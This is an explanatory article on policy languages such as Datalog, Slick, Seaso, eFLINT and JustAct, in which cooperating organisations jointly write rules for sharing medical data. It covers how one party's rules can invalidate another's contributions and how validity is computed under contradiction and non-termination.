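# Policy languages with which cooperating agents set requirements on one another's behaviour

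## Why would agents write rules for one another?

A policy language is a formal language for writing rules about what the participants in a system may do. It is precise enough for software to work out what follows from the rules. Usually one authority writes them, as when a company's security team decides who may open which file. Some multi-agent systems have no such authority. Instead, the agents, which are independent organisations or programs, each write some of the rules in a shared language, and some of those rules restrict the other agents. A group at the University of Amsterdam has developed the most detailed version of this arrangement, mainly for exchanging medical and other sensitive data between organisations.

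For example, several hospitals and a research institute might run a shared system for medical data in which nobody may read Amy's X-rays without her consent. Amy is a patient at one of the hospitals, which keeps the scans on its server. Dan works at the research institute and would like to use them in a study. No single party can fully specify even this simple-looking requirement. Lawyers know what counts as consent, the hospital knows which files are Amy's X-rays, the institute knows what its software does with a file once it arrives, and only Amy can give consent. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen (2024), in *Cooperative Specification via Composition Control*, use a version of this case to show how badly things can go when several people write one specification together.

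### The trouble with one rule book

Data exchange rarely involves a fixed group with settled rules. If it did, the partners would probably do better to agree on one rule book and let one of them run it, since everyone could read the same text and one machine could apply it. Esterhuyse (2025), in *Specification-Centric Multi-Agent Systems*, a doctoral thesis from the Amsterdam group, surveys platforms for sharing car-sensor data, aviation data and patient records, and attributes much of the difficulty to finding out what the participants require. They describe their requirements in different terms, and conflicts come to light late, causing delays while people renegotiate. The work never finishes, because vendors come and go and legislators change privacy law.

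Some of the conflicts come from opposed interests rather than misunderstandings. Researchers studying a rare disease need nearly every record, but an insurer may later penalise a patient who reveals a serious illness. Better wording won't remove that conflict, and whoever wrote a central rule book would be deciding it for everyone.

Agents may also need to keep some rules secret, because a rule can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital requires a second signature for scans from its HIV clinic. Anyone who can read that rule and see which scans it covers has a list of HIV patients. Esterhuyse reports that Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across organisations, keeps each organisation's local policy strictly separate from the shared part of the system for similar reasons. As a result, partners cannot plan around one another's rules, even harmless ones.

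Esterhuyse argues from other projects' experience and the parties' incentives, without directly comparing central and shared rule books. A central office with a quick revision process might cope with frequent rule changes, but the parties could not keep their rules secret from it, because it would have to see all the rules to apply them.

Letting every participant write rules also leaves open who checks them. In *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources*, Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues (2024), working independently of the Amsterdam group, designed MuAC, a language in which each user alone writes a policy stating what they will give away and what they want in return. In their example, a card game, Alice will give a spell book for a heavy weapon, Bob a light weapon for a spell book, and Carl a heavy weapon for a light one. No two of them can trade, but a three-way swap satisfies everybody.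 A single trusted third party, which can be a program on a blockchain, records who owns what and allows an exchange only if it respects the policies of all the users involved, so each user's rules bind the others.

JustAct, the Amsterdam group's framework, instead lets any agent check whether an action was permitted. The difference comes partly from the subject matter. A user can give away a card only once, so somebody has to keep count, and Ceragioli and colleagues cite a proof that fair exchange needs a trusted third party even in quite restricted cases. But anyone who has a set of rules can recompute whether those rules allow Dan to read a file.

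### Policies, facts and when to enforce them

A policy, in this field, is a set of formal rules about how agents may act, not the learned decision function that reinforcement learning calls a policy. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, similarly describes a policy as an explicit representation that a machine can process and that guides an autonomous party's decisions.

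An agent may be an organisation, a person or a program acting for either. The agents are autonomous, meaning that none of them runs the others, so Dan's institute can read a policy, understand it and do something else. For De Vos and colleagues, the basic trade-off in designing such systems is that the more freedom the agents keep, the less anyone can steer them.

A fact is a statement, such as "dan reads xrays", that a policy may or may not make true. A rule is an if-then line that makes a fact true whenever its conditions hold.

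A policy can't stop anyone by itself, so something has to enforce it. Ex-ante enforcement prevents a violation before it happens, as when the hospital's server refuses to send the file without Amy's consent. Ex-post enforcement detects a violation afterwards. A log records that Dan read the file, an auditor compares the log with the policy, and Dan is held accountable. Cederquist, Corin and colleagues (2005) built an early system that relies only on detection. Its agents send one another data along with policies on how it may be used. Nothing actively enforces those policies, but the agents are accountable for what they do and an authority may audit them.

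For X-rays prevention seems plainly preferable, since no audit can make Dan forget what was in them. But it only works where the hospital controls the machine. Once the institute holds a lawful copy, the hospital has no switch left to throw. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, go further and argue that, from a legal standpoint, no system can prevent every violation by design:

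- Different stakeholders read the same norm differently.
- Two norms that conflict can apply to one case.
- The details of a case can change how a norm applies to it.
- Some obligations require a person to do something, which software either cannot force or should leave to that person's choice.

If Amy withdraws consent and the law then obliges the institute to delete its copy, someone there still has to delete it. The paper concludes that a system must allow violations to occur, make them visible, and have penalties or compensation ready. That seems right for data that has already left its owner's control. But it is a weak argument for giving up prevention where the hospital can still refuse access, and most real systems will presumably use both.

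### Datalog in three rules

The languages that matter here borrow heavily from Datalog, a rule language that dates from the 1970s. The following program comes from Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen, with the names changed to fit the X-rays:

```
bad(A) :- no-access(A, D), access(A, D).
no-access(dan, xrays).
access(dan, xrays).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the comma between conditions means "and". Capital letters are variables, each of which can stand for any name but must keep the same one throughout the rule. So the first line means that A is bad if A has no right of access to D and A accesses D. The other two lines are rules without conditions, which state facts.

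To find out what follows, start with an empty set of facts and keep applying rules.

1. The first rule needs two facts and the set has neither, so it yields nothing. The other two rules need nothing, so `no-access(dan, xrays)` and `access(dan, xrays)` go into the set.
2. Now the first rule applies, with `dan` for A and `xrays` for D. The fact `bad(dan)` goes in.
3. On the next pass every rule yields only facts that are already there, and the procedure stops.

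The program makes those three facts true and every other statement false. `bad(eve)` is false because nothing in the program implies it. If the hospital adds `access(eve, xrays)`, only that fact becomes true, and `bad(eve)` stays false because no rule denies Eve access.

Rules can also feed themselves. With

```
holds(B, D) :- holds(A, D), sends(A, B, D).
```

a scan that goes from the hospital to the institute and on to the institute's partner ends up in the hands of all three, after two applications of the same rule. The procedure still stops, because the rules of plain Datalog can only recombine names that already occur in the program, and a finite stock of names makes a finite stock of facts. The order in which one tries the rules makes no difference either. As Krötzsch explains in *Modern Datalog* (2025), a set of lecture notes, one always arrives after finitely many steps at the same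 set of facts.

### What "not" changes

Slick, the language that the Amsterdam group now uses with JustAct, has the words `if`, `and` and `not` where Datalog traditionally has symbols, and its facts can follow English word order. Here is a complete policy:

```
sun if not clouds.
```

No rule yields `clouds`, so `clouds` is untrue, so `sun` is true. The word "not" means only that the policy gives no way to derive the fact. Nobody has looked at the sky. Now another agent adds a second rule:

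```
clouds.
```

The condition of the first rule fails, so `sun` no longer follows. In plain Datalog, an extra rule can add conclusions but never remove them. If the language includes "not", an extra rule can also remove them, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning.

The consent requirement needs this. A reading of the X-rays is a breach by default, and consent lifts the default:

```
Reader breaches if Reader reads xrays and not amy consents to Reader.
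dan reads xrays.
```

These two rules make `dan breaches` true. Adding `amy consents to dan.` removes the breach, which is right if Amy added the line, but Dan can add it just as easily. In Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen's version, a legal expert first introduces the notion of consent into a shared specification. Dan then contributes two lines, one recording that he processes Amy's X-rays and the other that she consents to it. The language does not distinguish between these lines. The legal expert meant consent to come only from the person concerned, but had no way to write that down. This problem motivates the interest in rules about the rules, particularly rules that make a peer's contribution invalid.

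### Agreeing on a few rules

Logic languages are often described as declarative, meaning that the author writes down what should be true and leaves the steps of the computation to the software. Krötzsch treats this as more an ideal than a fixed property, since people do rearrange their programs to make them run faster. Declarative languages are valuable to agents who don't trust one another because the answer depends only on the rules, so it is the same on the hospital's server as on Dan's laptop, and will be the same next year.

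So the hospitals and the institute do not have to negotiate over whether Dan, Eve or anyone who joins later is in breach. They only have to agree on one set of rules, which determines every answer. A page of rules can cover thousands of questions that nobody has thought of yet. Esterhuyse relies on the fact that agents who agree on the text of a specification in a deterministic language also agree on what it means.

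Agents must read the same set of rules to be sure of reaching the same conclusions. An agent who has not seen the line `clouds.` will still conclude `sun`, and will have reasoned correctly. This is awkward when some of the rules are confidential. Much of the design of JustAct deals with this problem by having the agent who acts present the particular rules that justify the action.

The agents' agreement also has limits. Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *eFLINT*, distinguish three easily confused activities. Interpretation turns legal texts into rules. Qualification turns events into facts. In their example, a raised arm is a request to ask a question in a classroom and a bid at an auction. Assessment applies the rules to the facts. Datalog and its relatives automate assessment. If Dan opens a thumbnail of one of the scans, somebody has to decide whether `dan reads xrays` belongs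 in the policy, and two agents can disagree about that even if they agree on every derivation.

### From eFLINT to JustAct

This line of work begins with eFLINT, a language that van Binsbergen and colleagues published in 2020 for turning laws, contracts and organisational policies into executable specifications. An eFLINT specification has facts, acts that change the facts, and duties that someone can violate. Their case study formalised parts of the European Union's data protection regulation that deal with consent and the right to have one's data corrected.

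Esterhuyse joined the group as a doctoral student and asked how the approach could work once everything about the system was distributed. The first answer was Seaso, a smaller language in which a contributor can seal part of a specification against later additions. According to the thesis, no venue accepted the Seaso paper, and Esterhuyse came to care more about the ideas than about the language.

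*JustAct*, presented in June 2024 at a conference in Groningen, introduced the framework for justifying actions with policies. In October 2024, Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen described the general problem of writing a specification together and tried their remedies on Datalog, eFLINT and Alloy, a language for modelling software. Slick grew out of Seaso and the October paper. It has a simpler definition and more expressive rules than Seaso, but gives up the checks that software can make without working out what a policy implies.

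The September 2025 thesis combines Slick and JustAct and tests them on Brane's medical data scenarios. A longer article on the combination also came out in 2025, and its 2026 revision adds definitions and theorems in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Esterhuyse, van Binsbergen and their colleague Tim Müller wrote most of this work, so the people who tested Slick and JustAct are the ones who designed them.

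## How does an agent write a rule that makes a peer's contribution invalid?

Dan could forge Amy's consent because the shared language gave nobody a way to reject a line. In Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen's approach, the agents agree before writing anything that every version of their shared program must pass a test defined by the language. They then take turns adding to the program, keeping the existing text, and each addition is allowed only if the longer program still passes. If Bob, the legal expert in the example, wants to stop Dan, he has to add something that lets the program pass now but makes it fail once Dan adds the forged line.

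No agent deletes anything in this process. It is inspired by smart contracts, which are programs that several parties run jointly to hold one another to a deal. A partner who has done a lot of work because of a contract would object if the others could retract it.

### A definition of control

The account covers any language with five parts, which together make up a language schema, ⟨P, M, ⟦·⟧, ∘, ✓⟩:

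- P is the set of programs, the texts that agents write.
- M is the set of models, the things a program can mean. In Datalog a model is a set of true facts.
- ⟦·⟧ is the function that takes each program to its model.
- ∘ joins two programs into one. In Datalog it puts their rules together.
- ✓ is the test that picks out the valid programs.

A contribution p2 refines a valid program p1 if adding it changes neither the model nor the validity:

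```
p1 ▷ p2   means   ✓(p1)  and  ✓(p1 ∘ p2)  and  ⟦p1⟧ = ⟦p1 ∘ p2⟧
```

Refinement looks pointless, since by definition it leaves the meaning alone. But it can change what other people may add afterwards. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen capture this with control triples. Three programs ⟨p1, p2, p3⟩ form a control triple if

```
p1 ▷ p2   and   ✓(p1 ∘ p3)   and   not ✓(p1 ∘ p2 ∘ p3)
```

In each triple, someone could add p3 to p1, but not once p2 is there. Whoever writes p1 can therefore include p2 to block p3 in advance, without changing what p1 means.

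In one toy language, a program is a set of natural numbers, and its model is the largest number in the set, or 0 if the set is empty. Composition is set union, and a set is valid if no number in it is divisible by another. Suppose Amy wants the model to be 6. If she contributes {6}, Bob may add 10. If she contributes {5, 6}, the model is still 6, but Bob may not add 10 because it is divisible by 5. The control triple is ⟨{6}, {5}, {10}⟩. Bob can still add 13, and if Amy then adds 11, the set is {5, 6, 11, 13} and the model is 13.

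This control is imprecise because the 5 also excludes 15, 20 and all other multiples of 5. Amy cannot be more selective, because any refinement of {6} that excludes 10 must contain 5. Bob cannot tell whether Amy objects to 10 or just likes the number 5. The existence of control triples only means that contributors can block something, and whether they can block what they object to depends on the language.

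### Four versions of Datalog

Bob begins with a rule that makes permission depend on consent:

```
may-read(R, xrays) :- consents(amy, R).
```

Dan can cheat by adding `consents(amy, dan).`, which forges Amy's consent, or `may-read(dan, xrays).`, which bypasses it. In ordinary Datalog, all grammatical programs are equally valid. If ✓ accepts them all, there are no control triples and Dan may add either line. Even if Dan is honest, he cannot tell whether Bob left `may-read(dan, xrays)` out of his program because he forgot it, left it for others to decide, or would object to it.

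**Error rules.** The smallest change is to give one fact a special role. A program is now valid if and only if the fact `error` is not in its model, or ✓(p) = (error ∉ ⟦p⟧). Everything else about Datalog stays the same. Bob can add

```
error :- consents(amy, dan).
```

This rule yields nothing until someone asserts the consent, so it refines Bob's program. When Dan adds the forged line, `error` becomes true and the program is invalid. An error rule can also combine conditions. Bob can write `error :- reads(R, xrays), works-for(R, insurer).` to rule out any set of contributions, whoever wrote them, that together make an insurer's employee a reader of the scans.

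These rules are integrity constraints like those in answer-set programming, a relative of Datalog for solving search problems. In answer-set programming, a constraint discards the solutions that break it, but here an invalid program keeps its model, so Dan can look up which facts led to `error`.

An error rule can block a peer's contribution only if it is added first. The order of the rules doesn't change a Datalog program's model, but the agents have agreed that each contribution must leave the program valid. If Dan's forged line is already there, adding Bob's error rule would make the program invalid, so Bob's contribution fails. The forgery then remains, because nobody can delete anything.

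The more serious problem is that Bob's rule also rejects the same line when Amy writes it. This kind of error rule applies to content regardless of who contributes it, so Bob must either let anyone give Amy's consent or let no one give it, including Amy.

**Names in rules.** The next version requires every contributor to sign. If the conclusion of a rule has any arguments, the first one must be the name of the agent contributing the rule. Now only Amy can contribute a rule that concludes `consents(amy, dan)`, which disposes of the forgery. Bob has to sign as well:

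```
may-read(bob, R, xrays) :- consents(amy, R).
```

Dan can still write `may-read(dan, dan, xrays).`, in which Dan asserts that Dan may read the scans. But this line now differs from anything Bob's rule produces, so Bob can reject it with `error :- may-read(dan, R, xrays).` without affecting permission based on real consent.

With signing, most relations need an extra slot for the author, and the slots are easy to confuse. In Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen's example of this version, Amy contributes `no-access(amy, amy, data1)` and a rule that makes it an error if `no-access(X, X, data1)` is true for any X, so her first statement triggers the error. Esterhuyse later replaced the example with one about voting, in which Amy votes for Bob and makes it an error for anyone to vote for themselves.

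The scheme also assumes that the software knows who sent what, for instance from digital signatures. Since `error` has no arguments, anybody may write a rule that concludes it, and the language does not rank Bob's error rules above Dan's. Dan could contribute `error :- withdraws(amy, dan).`, after which Amy could not record a withdrawal of consent.

**Seals.** Bob's last error rule names Dan, so it does nothing about Eve, who joins next month. Plain Datalog has no way to say "anyone but Bob". A seal does:

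```
seal consents except by amy.
seal may-read except by bob.
```

In this version, a program is invalid if and only if it contains a seal on some relation and a rule for that relation from an agent the seal does not exempt. `error` is again an ordinary fact. The idea of a seal comes from the keyword `private` in programming languages such as Java, where it stops other parts of a program from accessing a piece of code.

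Software can check a seal just by comparing names, without working out what the program implies. This also lets agents draw conclusions about contributions they have not seen. Anyone who has read Bob's two seals knows that no valid version of the specification will ever contain a `may-read` fact signed by Dan or Eve.

The table shows what happens to four additions after Bob has written the rules above.

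| Version of Datalog | Dan forges Amy's consent | Dan grants himself permission | Eve grants herself permission | Amy consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every program valid | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Error rule against consent for Dan | rejected | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Signed rules, error rule against Dan's permission | rejected | rejected | accepted | accepted |
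| Signed rules and seals | rejected | rejected | rejected | accepted |

Seals work best in this example, partly because it has only one patient. A seal covers a whole relation, so `seal consents except by amy` also prevents Carl, another patient, from recording his own consent in the same form. A hospital would have to list every patient in the seal. Esterhuyse gives a similar case, in which no seal can stop Bob from asserting `vote(amy)` while leaving him free to assert `vote(bob)`.

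A seal also doesn't stop others from making facts true indirectly. If Amy writes `consents(amy, R) :- approves(board, R).` and the ethics board then approves Dan, Amy's consent follows without anyone breaking the seal. That is fine if Amy meant to delegate the decision.

### How Slick records who said what

In Slick the authors don't have to sign their rules, because software does it for them. An agent sends a message, which consists of the agent's name and some rules, and when other agents extract the policy from the message, each rule gains a second conclusion. In an example from *JustAct*, Amy sends

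```
error if bob reads data1.
```

and the extracted policy is

```
error and amy says error if bob reads data1.
```

In Slick, a rule with several conclusions is shorthand for several rules with the same conditions. Amy's message therefore yields two rules, one concluding `error` and the other `amy says error`. If Bob reads the data, the policy is invalid, and its model also contains `amy says error`, which shows that the rule that made it invalid was Amy's.

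Dan's forgery now comes out as

```
amy consents to dan and dan says (amy consents to dan).
```

The consent is true, as Dan intended, but no rule of Dan's can make it true without also making `dan says (amy consents to dan)` true. Bob can therefore write

```
error if Author says (Person consents to Reader)
  and diff {Author Person}.
```

The condition `diff` holds when the terms in the braces differ. This one rule expresses Bob's original requirement. It covers every patient and every forger, including people who join later, and leaves Amy and Carl free to consent for themselves. Plain Datalog can't express the rule because it has no way to test whether two names differ.

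The rule also closes the loophole that "not" gave Dan. A forged consent still removes the breach, but now it makes the policy invalid.

### What went wrong in Alloy and eFLINT

Datalog is a convenient test bed, but people write real specifications in richer languages. Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen worked through the consent case in Alloy and eFLINT, with Amy as the system's administrator, and found a different problem in each.

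An Alloy specification consists largely of constraints, and its model is the set of situations that satisfy them. A specification naturally counts as valid if it is well formed and at least one situation satisfies it. In the example, Amy first describes a system in which processing and consent can change from one state to the next. Bob adds that every piece of data has exactly one subject and that only the subject can consent to its processing. Amy then adds that the system can reach any conceivable consent from any state, presumably so that it never gets stuck without consent.

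These last two requirements conflict, because "any conceivable consent" includes consent from people whom the data does not concern, which Bob has just ruled out. Both can hold only if the system has no states or only one agent. Alloy's analysis tool finds such degenerate situations, so the specification still counts as valid. Then Dan adds that Dan and Amy are two different agents and that Dan processes some data. No situation now satisfies every requirement, so the specification becomes invalid. Dan appears to be at fault, although the conflict is between Amy's and Bob's requirements, and since the tool has no situation to show, Dan has nothing to start a diagnosis from.

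The proposed repair is to prefix every part of the specification with its contributor's name and to add seals. If Bob writes `seal consent except by bob`, Amy's requirement about reachable consent breaks the seal, and the conflict appears where it arose. This helps only where someone foresaw that others might misuse a term, and other conflicts remain as hard to trace as before.

eFLINT has the opposite weakness, in that almost nothing a contributor writes is safe from the next one. Bob defines a duty: whoever processes a person's data must get that person's consent. The duty lapses once the consent exists, and starting to process the data without it is a violation. The specification counts as valid if it is well formed and contains no violations. Dan then contributes three statements. One records that Dan has started to process Amy's X-rays, another exempts Dan from the duty, and the last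 gives Dan everybody's consent. The specification remains valid, because Dan has removed the violation along with the duty.

Dan could also have redefined the duty from scratch, since a new definition in eFLINT overrides earlier ones. Simply banning such changes would not do, because people who formalise laws need to follow amendments. What Bob lacks is a way to mark which amendments are acceptable. The proposed version of eFLINT makes four changes:

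- A new definition that overrides an earlier one makes the specification invalid.
- The clause `Seal Conditions` stops later contributors from attaching further conditions to a fact or duty, which is how Dan became exempt.
- Every fact carries the name of the agent whose rule produced it.
- The clause `Erroneous when` describes facts that make the specification invalid.

Bob can now seal the duty and declare consent erroneous when the contributor is not the person consenting. Dan's contribution violates both requirements, and each violation can be traced to the statement that sets the requirement and the statement that breaks it.

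Esterhuyse and van Binsbergen describe these extensions as conceptual and had not implemented them in any existing language. They ask for case studies to evaluate the extensions thoroughly. The evidence that the extended languages would be easier to work with consists of a few short examples that the designers wrote themselves.

### Breaking a duty and spoiling the specification

In the repaired eFLINT, Dan can still add the statement that he has started to process Amy's X-rays without consent. The specification stays valid and shows that Dan has violated a duty.

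The language deliberately lets a specification remain valid when some rules are broken. If every violation made it invalid, the agents could never describe a system in which somebody had broken a rule. A hospital that discovered Dan's breach and tried to record it would have its contribution rejected. Rules about penalties or notifying the patient would also be useless, because they apply only when there has been a breach.

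In Slick, an author makes the distinction by choosing what a rule concludes. The rule that concludes `Reader breaches` when someone reads the X-rays without consent identifies an action that Dan could take and the others would want to know about. The `error` rule about forged consent restricts what Dan may write. Authors don't have to keep this distinction, and adding `error if Reader breaches.` removes it. But forged consent should be an `error`, because it would corrupt the record that everyone relies on to establish whether a breach took place.

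### Seaso and Slick compared

Unlike the extensions to Alloy and eFLINT, Seaso and Slick both exist as working interpreters. Esterhuyse built Seaso around seals. Contributors declare relations, say what types of things they relate, and write rules much like Datalog's. They can mark a relation with `emit`, which means that its facts are undesirable, or with `seal`, which forbids anyone to add further rules for it. Seaso's seals have no exceptions for named agents and apply only to rules that come later. For example:

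```
rule party(U) :- U, !blacklisted(U).
rule blacklisted(user("Dan")).
seal party.
```

The sign `!` means "not". Users are parties to the data exchange unless they are on the blacklist. Dan is on the blacklist, and a seal prevents anyone from adding another way to become a party, so he stays excluded whatever anyone contributes later. Without the seal, a later rule could make him a party.

Software can check types and seals without any inference, so contributors find out quickly whether their parts fit together and, if not, which line is at fault. But the check doesn't protect a sealed relation from changes to the unsealed relations it is derived from. In Esterhuyse's case study, 16 program fragments together describe a data exchange system. One of them describes an arrangement in which an organisation sends its software to another, which runs it on local data and returns the results. The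 fragment seals the relations for roles, including `consumer`, and Esterhuyse concludes that no agent can now consume results without having supplied software. However, an earlier fragment also derives `consumer` from a general relation called `playRole`, which nobody sealed. A later line that gives Eve the role of consumer through `playRole` therefore makes her a consumer without breaking any seal. To be sure of a sealed relation, a contributor has to check everything its rules depend on, directly or indirectly.

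Esterhuyse's later comparison of the languages also gives Seaso a stricter definition of validity, under which any undesirable fact makes the program invalid. Software has to compute the model after all to apply this definition. The definition also brings back the confusion between violations and invalidity, because the case study uses `emit` for events such as data leaks. Esterhuyse suggests a separate mark, `flaw`, for mistakes by contributors, but the Seaso prototype does not include it.

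Slick has neither types nor seals. The only test is whether `error` is true, and software has to compute the model to find out. But agents can state requirements that combine the content of a contribution with its author, as in the rule about consent. They can also more easily change how they describe things. Suppose Amy defines access in eFLINT as a pair of an agent and a piece of data, and defines consent in terms of it. If Bob later wants to distinguish accesses at different times, he cannot add a slot without discarding Amy's definition. In Seaso, Amy can prepare for this by reserving a slot whose contents someone else will define. Slick facts can have any shape, so Bob can write longer ones alongside Amy's, but Amy's rules will match them only if she left a variable in the right place.

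Seals seem sufficient for a division of labour, such as leaving the definition of consent to the lawyers, and they are much easier to check. The rule that nobody may consent for somebody else depends on the content of each fact, so it needs something like Slick's `error`. The drawback is that a contributor can write Slick rules that would produce new facts forever, and software that had to wait for the complete model could never tell whether the policy was valid.

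## How is validity computed when rules conflict or never finish?

A Slick policy is valid if `error` is not true in it, so software that checks validity has to work out which facts are true. This is hard when the policy's rules contradict one another, so that no assignment of true or false to the facts satisfies them all, or when the rules keep producing new facts forever. Agents who only half understand their peers' rules will probably write both kinds of policy by accident, and an agent with something to gain could write them on purpose.

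### What a Slick policy may contain

In outline, the grammar of a rule is:

```
rule       =  atom and atom ...  if  condition and condition ... .
condition  =  atom  |  same { atom atom ... }  |  diff { atom atom ... }
atom       =  word  |  Variable  |  ( atom atom ... )
```

The word `not` may come before any condition. The part before `if` is the head of the rule and the part after it is the body. If a rule has no body, its head holds unconditionally. An atom without variables is a fact.

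Atoms can contain other atoms to any depth, as in `dan says (amy consents to dan)`, which plain Datalog does not allow. A variable can appear in any position and stand for a fact of any size. An author can write `error if dan Verb xrays.` to stop Dan from reading, copying or deleting the scans. The condition `same` holds if all the items in its braces are identical, and `diff` holds if every pair differs. Neither holds for `amy`, `amy` and `bob`, so `not same` is a weaker condition than `diff`.

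Rules must also be safe, which means that every variable in the head must occur in a body atom that has no `not` in front of it. The rule `Reader is trusted if not Reader is banned.` is unsafe because it would make infinitely many facts true, one for every possible term that is not banned. Adding the condition `Reader is staff` fixes the rule, because the software then has to check only the known staff.

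The usual safety condition is stricter. *Efficient Computation of the Well-Founded Semantics over Big Data* (2014) applies it to every variable in the rule, including those that occur only in the body. This guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on which names are available. Slick accepts `error if not Person consents to dan.`, which, read literally, makes every policy that contains it invalid, because `Person` can stand for anything and something, such as the word `xrays`, always fails to consent. The rule's author presumably wants an error only if nobody consents.

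### Rules that contradict one another

The designers of Slick illustrate contradiction with three contributions, from Amy, Bob and Dan respectively:

```
amy leads if bob leads.
bob leads if not amy leads.
dan leads.
```

If Amy doesn't lead, Bob leads, which makes Amy lead. If Amy does lead, Bob's rule doesn't apply, so nothing makes either of them lead.

Esterhuyse argues that when a policy contains a contradiction, a language cannot guarantee all three of these properties: every fact is either true or false, every true fact has a rule that explains it, and the rest of the policy stays usable. The smallest example is the rule `x if not x`. If `x` is true, no rule explains it, because the only rule for `x` requires it to be untrue. If `x` is false, the software has ignored the rule. eFLINT does not guarantee that every true fact has an explanation. It applies the rule while `x` is still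 untrue, then keeps `x` true even though the rule's condition no longer holds.

Stable-model semantics, the basis of answer-set solvers such as Clingo, gives up on the whole policy. To find a stable model, guess a set of true facts. Delete every rule with a `not` condition that the guess contradicts, drop the remaining `not` conditions, and apply the rules that are left. The guess is a stable model if exactly the same facts come out. Every guess here must include Dan, since Dan's rule has no conditions, so there are four to try:

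| Guess: who leads | Bob's rule becomes | Who comes out as leading |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | `bob leads.` | Dan, Bob, Amy |
| Dan, Amy | (deleted) | Dan |
| Dan, Bob | `bob leads.` | Dan, Bob, Amy |
| Dan, Bob, Amy | (deleted) | Dan |

No guess reproduces itself, so the program has no stable model, and even whether Dan leads can't be determined, though nobody disputes it. Other programs have more than one stable model. If Amy leads when Bob doesn't and Bob leads when Amy doesn't, Amy leads in one model and Bob leads in the other, so agents with the same policy can still disagree about who leads.

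Slick uses the well-founded semantics, under which a fact can be true, false or unknown. Each policy still has exactly one interpretation, and a contradiction affects only the facts that depend on it.

### The alternating fixpoint

The usual way to compute this reading works with two sets, one too small and one too large, and brings them together. In the notation of *Causal Resolution of Undefined Answers in Datalog with Negation* (2026), let g(X) be the set of facts that come out if one guesses X and carries out the deletion step above. Then:

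```
K0 = {}      U0 = g(K0)      K1 = g(U0)      U1 = g(K1)      ...
```

A larger guess deletes more rules, so it yields fewer facts. K0 is empty, so U0 is an overestimate that contains everything that could follow if every `not` condition held. Using U0 as the next guess deletes too many rules, so K1 is an underestimate and everything in it is certain. From there the K sets can only grow and the U sets can only shrink. Once they stop changing, the facts in K are true, those outside U are false, and those in U but not in K are unknown.

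For Amy, Bob and Dan, leaving out the `says` facts that record authorship:

1. K0 is empty, so no rule is deleted and Bob's `not` condition drops out. `dan leads` and `bob leads` follow at once, and then `amy leads`. U0 contains all three.
2. U0 contains `amy leads`, so Bob's rule goes. Amy's rule now has nothing to work with. K1 contains only `dan leads`.
3. K1 does not contain `amy leads`, so Bob's rule comes back and U1 again contains all three facts.
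4. K2 is the same as K1, and the procedure stops.

Dan leads, and it is unknown whether Amy or Bob leads. `eve leads` is false because it is not in the overestimate. If a policy contains no contradiction of this kind, as with `sun if not clouds.`, the two sets end up equal and nothing is unknown.

This robustness is the main reason for choosing the well-founded semantics, but the case study barely tests it. Esterhuyse notes that the two semantics give the same results for every policy in the thesis's JustAct chapter, so the argument relies on small examples like this one.

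### When `error` itself is unknown

The third value creates a difficulty for validity. Suppose a task may run only when it is ready:

```
executed.
error if executed and not ready.
ready if not ready.
```

The middle line is a simplified version of a rule in Esterhuyse's hospital case study. The last line is the earlier contradiction. With K0 empty, U0 contains `executed`, `ready` and `error`. Since U0 contains `ready`, the procedure removes both rules with `not ready`, and K1 contains only `executed`. U1 is the same as U0, so the procedure stops with `ready` and `error` both unknown.

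Under Slick's definition, unknown counts as not true, so this policy is valid. The task has run and no rule establishes that it was ready. Without the self-contradictory last line, the rule against running it would therefore make `error` true and the policy invalid. This verdict is derived from the published definitions, not from a test run.

The Rust code released with *JustAct* includes an example file on unknown truths, and the interpreter returns the true facts and the unknown facts as two separate lists. Esterhuyse writes that the validity check tests whether `error` is true, and that for JustAct's purposes unknown and false can be treated alike.

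This matters for the consent rules, because Dan can use the same trick. One rule made Dan's reading of the X-rays a breach unless Amy consented, and an error rule rejected consent that anyone gave on another person's behalf. Suppose Dan contributes:

```
amy consents to dan if not amy consents to dan.
```

The consent is unknown, so the breach is unknown. The software also adds `dan says (amy consents to dan)` as a second conclusion of the rule, and this is unknown too. The error rule depends on that fact, so `error` is also unknown.

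| Dan's contribution about consent | `dan breaches` | `error` | Valid in Slick | Valid if `error` must be false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | true | false | yes | yes |
| Amy consents | false | true | no | no |
| Amy consents if she does not consent | unknown | unknown | yes | no |

Dan has removed the breach without triggering the error. The case study's agreement seems open to the same move. One of its error rules forbids reading a hospital's data unless the hospital says that it authorises the reading, and another forbids writing rules about what somebody else says. If Dan writes a rule that the hospital says it authorises the reading if it does not say so, both errors become unknown, while it stays true that Dan reads the data.

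For most facts, treating unknown as not true is cautious. If it is unknown whether Amy consents, a rule that requires her consent doesn't apply. For `error`, it is permissive, because a policy passes unless `error` is true. Policy authors can't fix this in the error rules, because Slick has no condition that holds exactly when a fact is unknown. For example, if `ready` is unknown, so is `not ready`. They could make `executed` itself depend on `ready`, but only if they control the rules for `executed`, and error rules exist largely for cases where they don't.

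The obvious fix is to require that `error` be false. The software would then check that `error` is missing from the final U rather than from the final K. It already computes both sets, so the stricter test adds almost no computation.

The stricter test would reject some policies that Slick now accepts. If someone adds `error if bob leads.` to the three lines about leadership, the current test accepts the resulting policy and the stricter one rejects it. Rejection seems right, because the agents cannot show that Bob doesn't lead. Contradictions that don't affect `error` would remain harmless. The stricter test wouldn't make deliberate sabotage any easier, since anyone who wants to spoil a policy can already write `error.` in it. Accidental contradictions would cause more rejections, and whoever wrote the conflicting rules would have to fix them, but that seems acceptable for a test meant to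 protect people's requirements.

### Policies that never finish

The other obstacle comes from nested facts. Esterhuyse gives this example:

```
Fact is true if Fact.
it is raining.
```

`it is raining` implies `(it is raining) is true`, which implies `((it is raining) is true) is true`, and so on without end. Such loops also arise in serious policies. In the thesis version of the hospital agreement, a rule that derives who says what would have produced endless facts in which the consortium says that the consortium says something, so Esterhuyse had to add a condition that excludes the agreement's own message.

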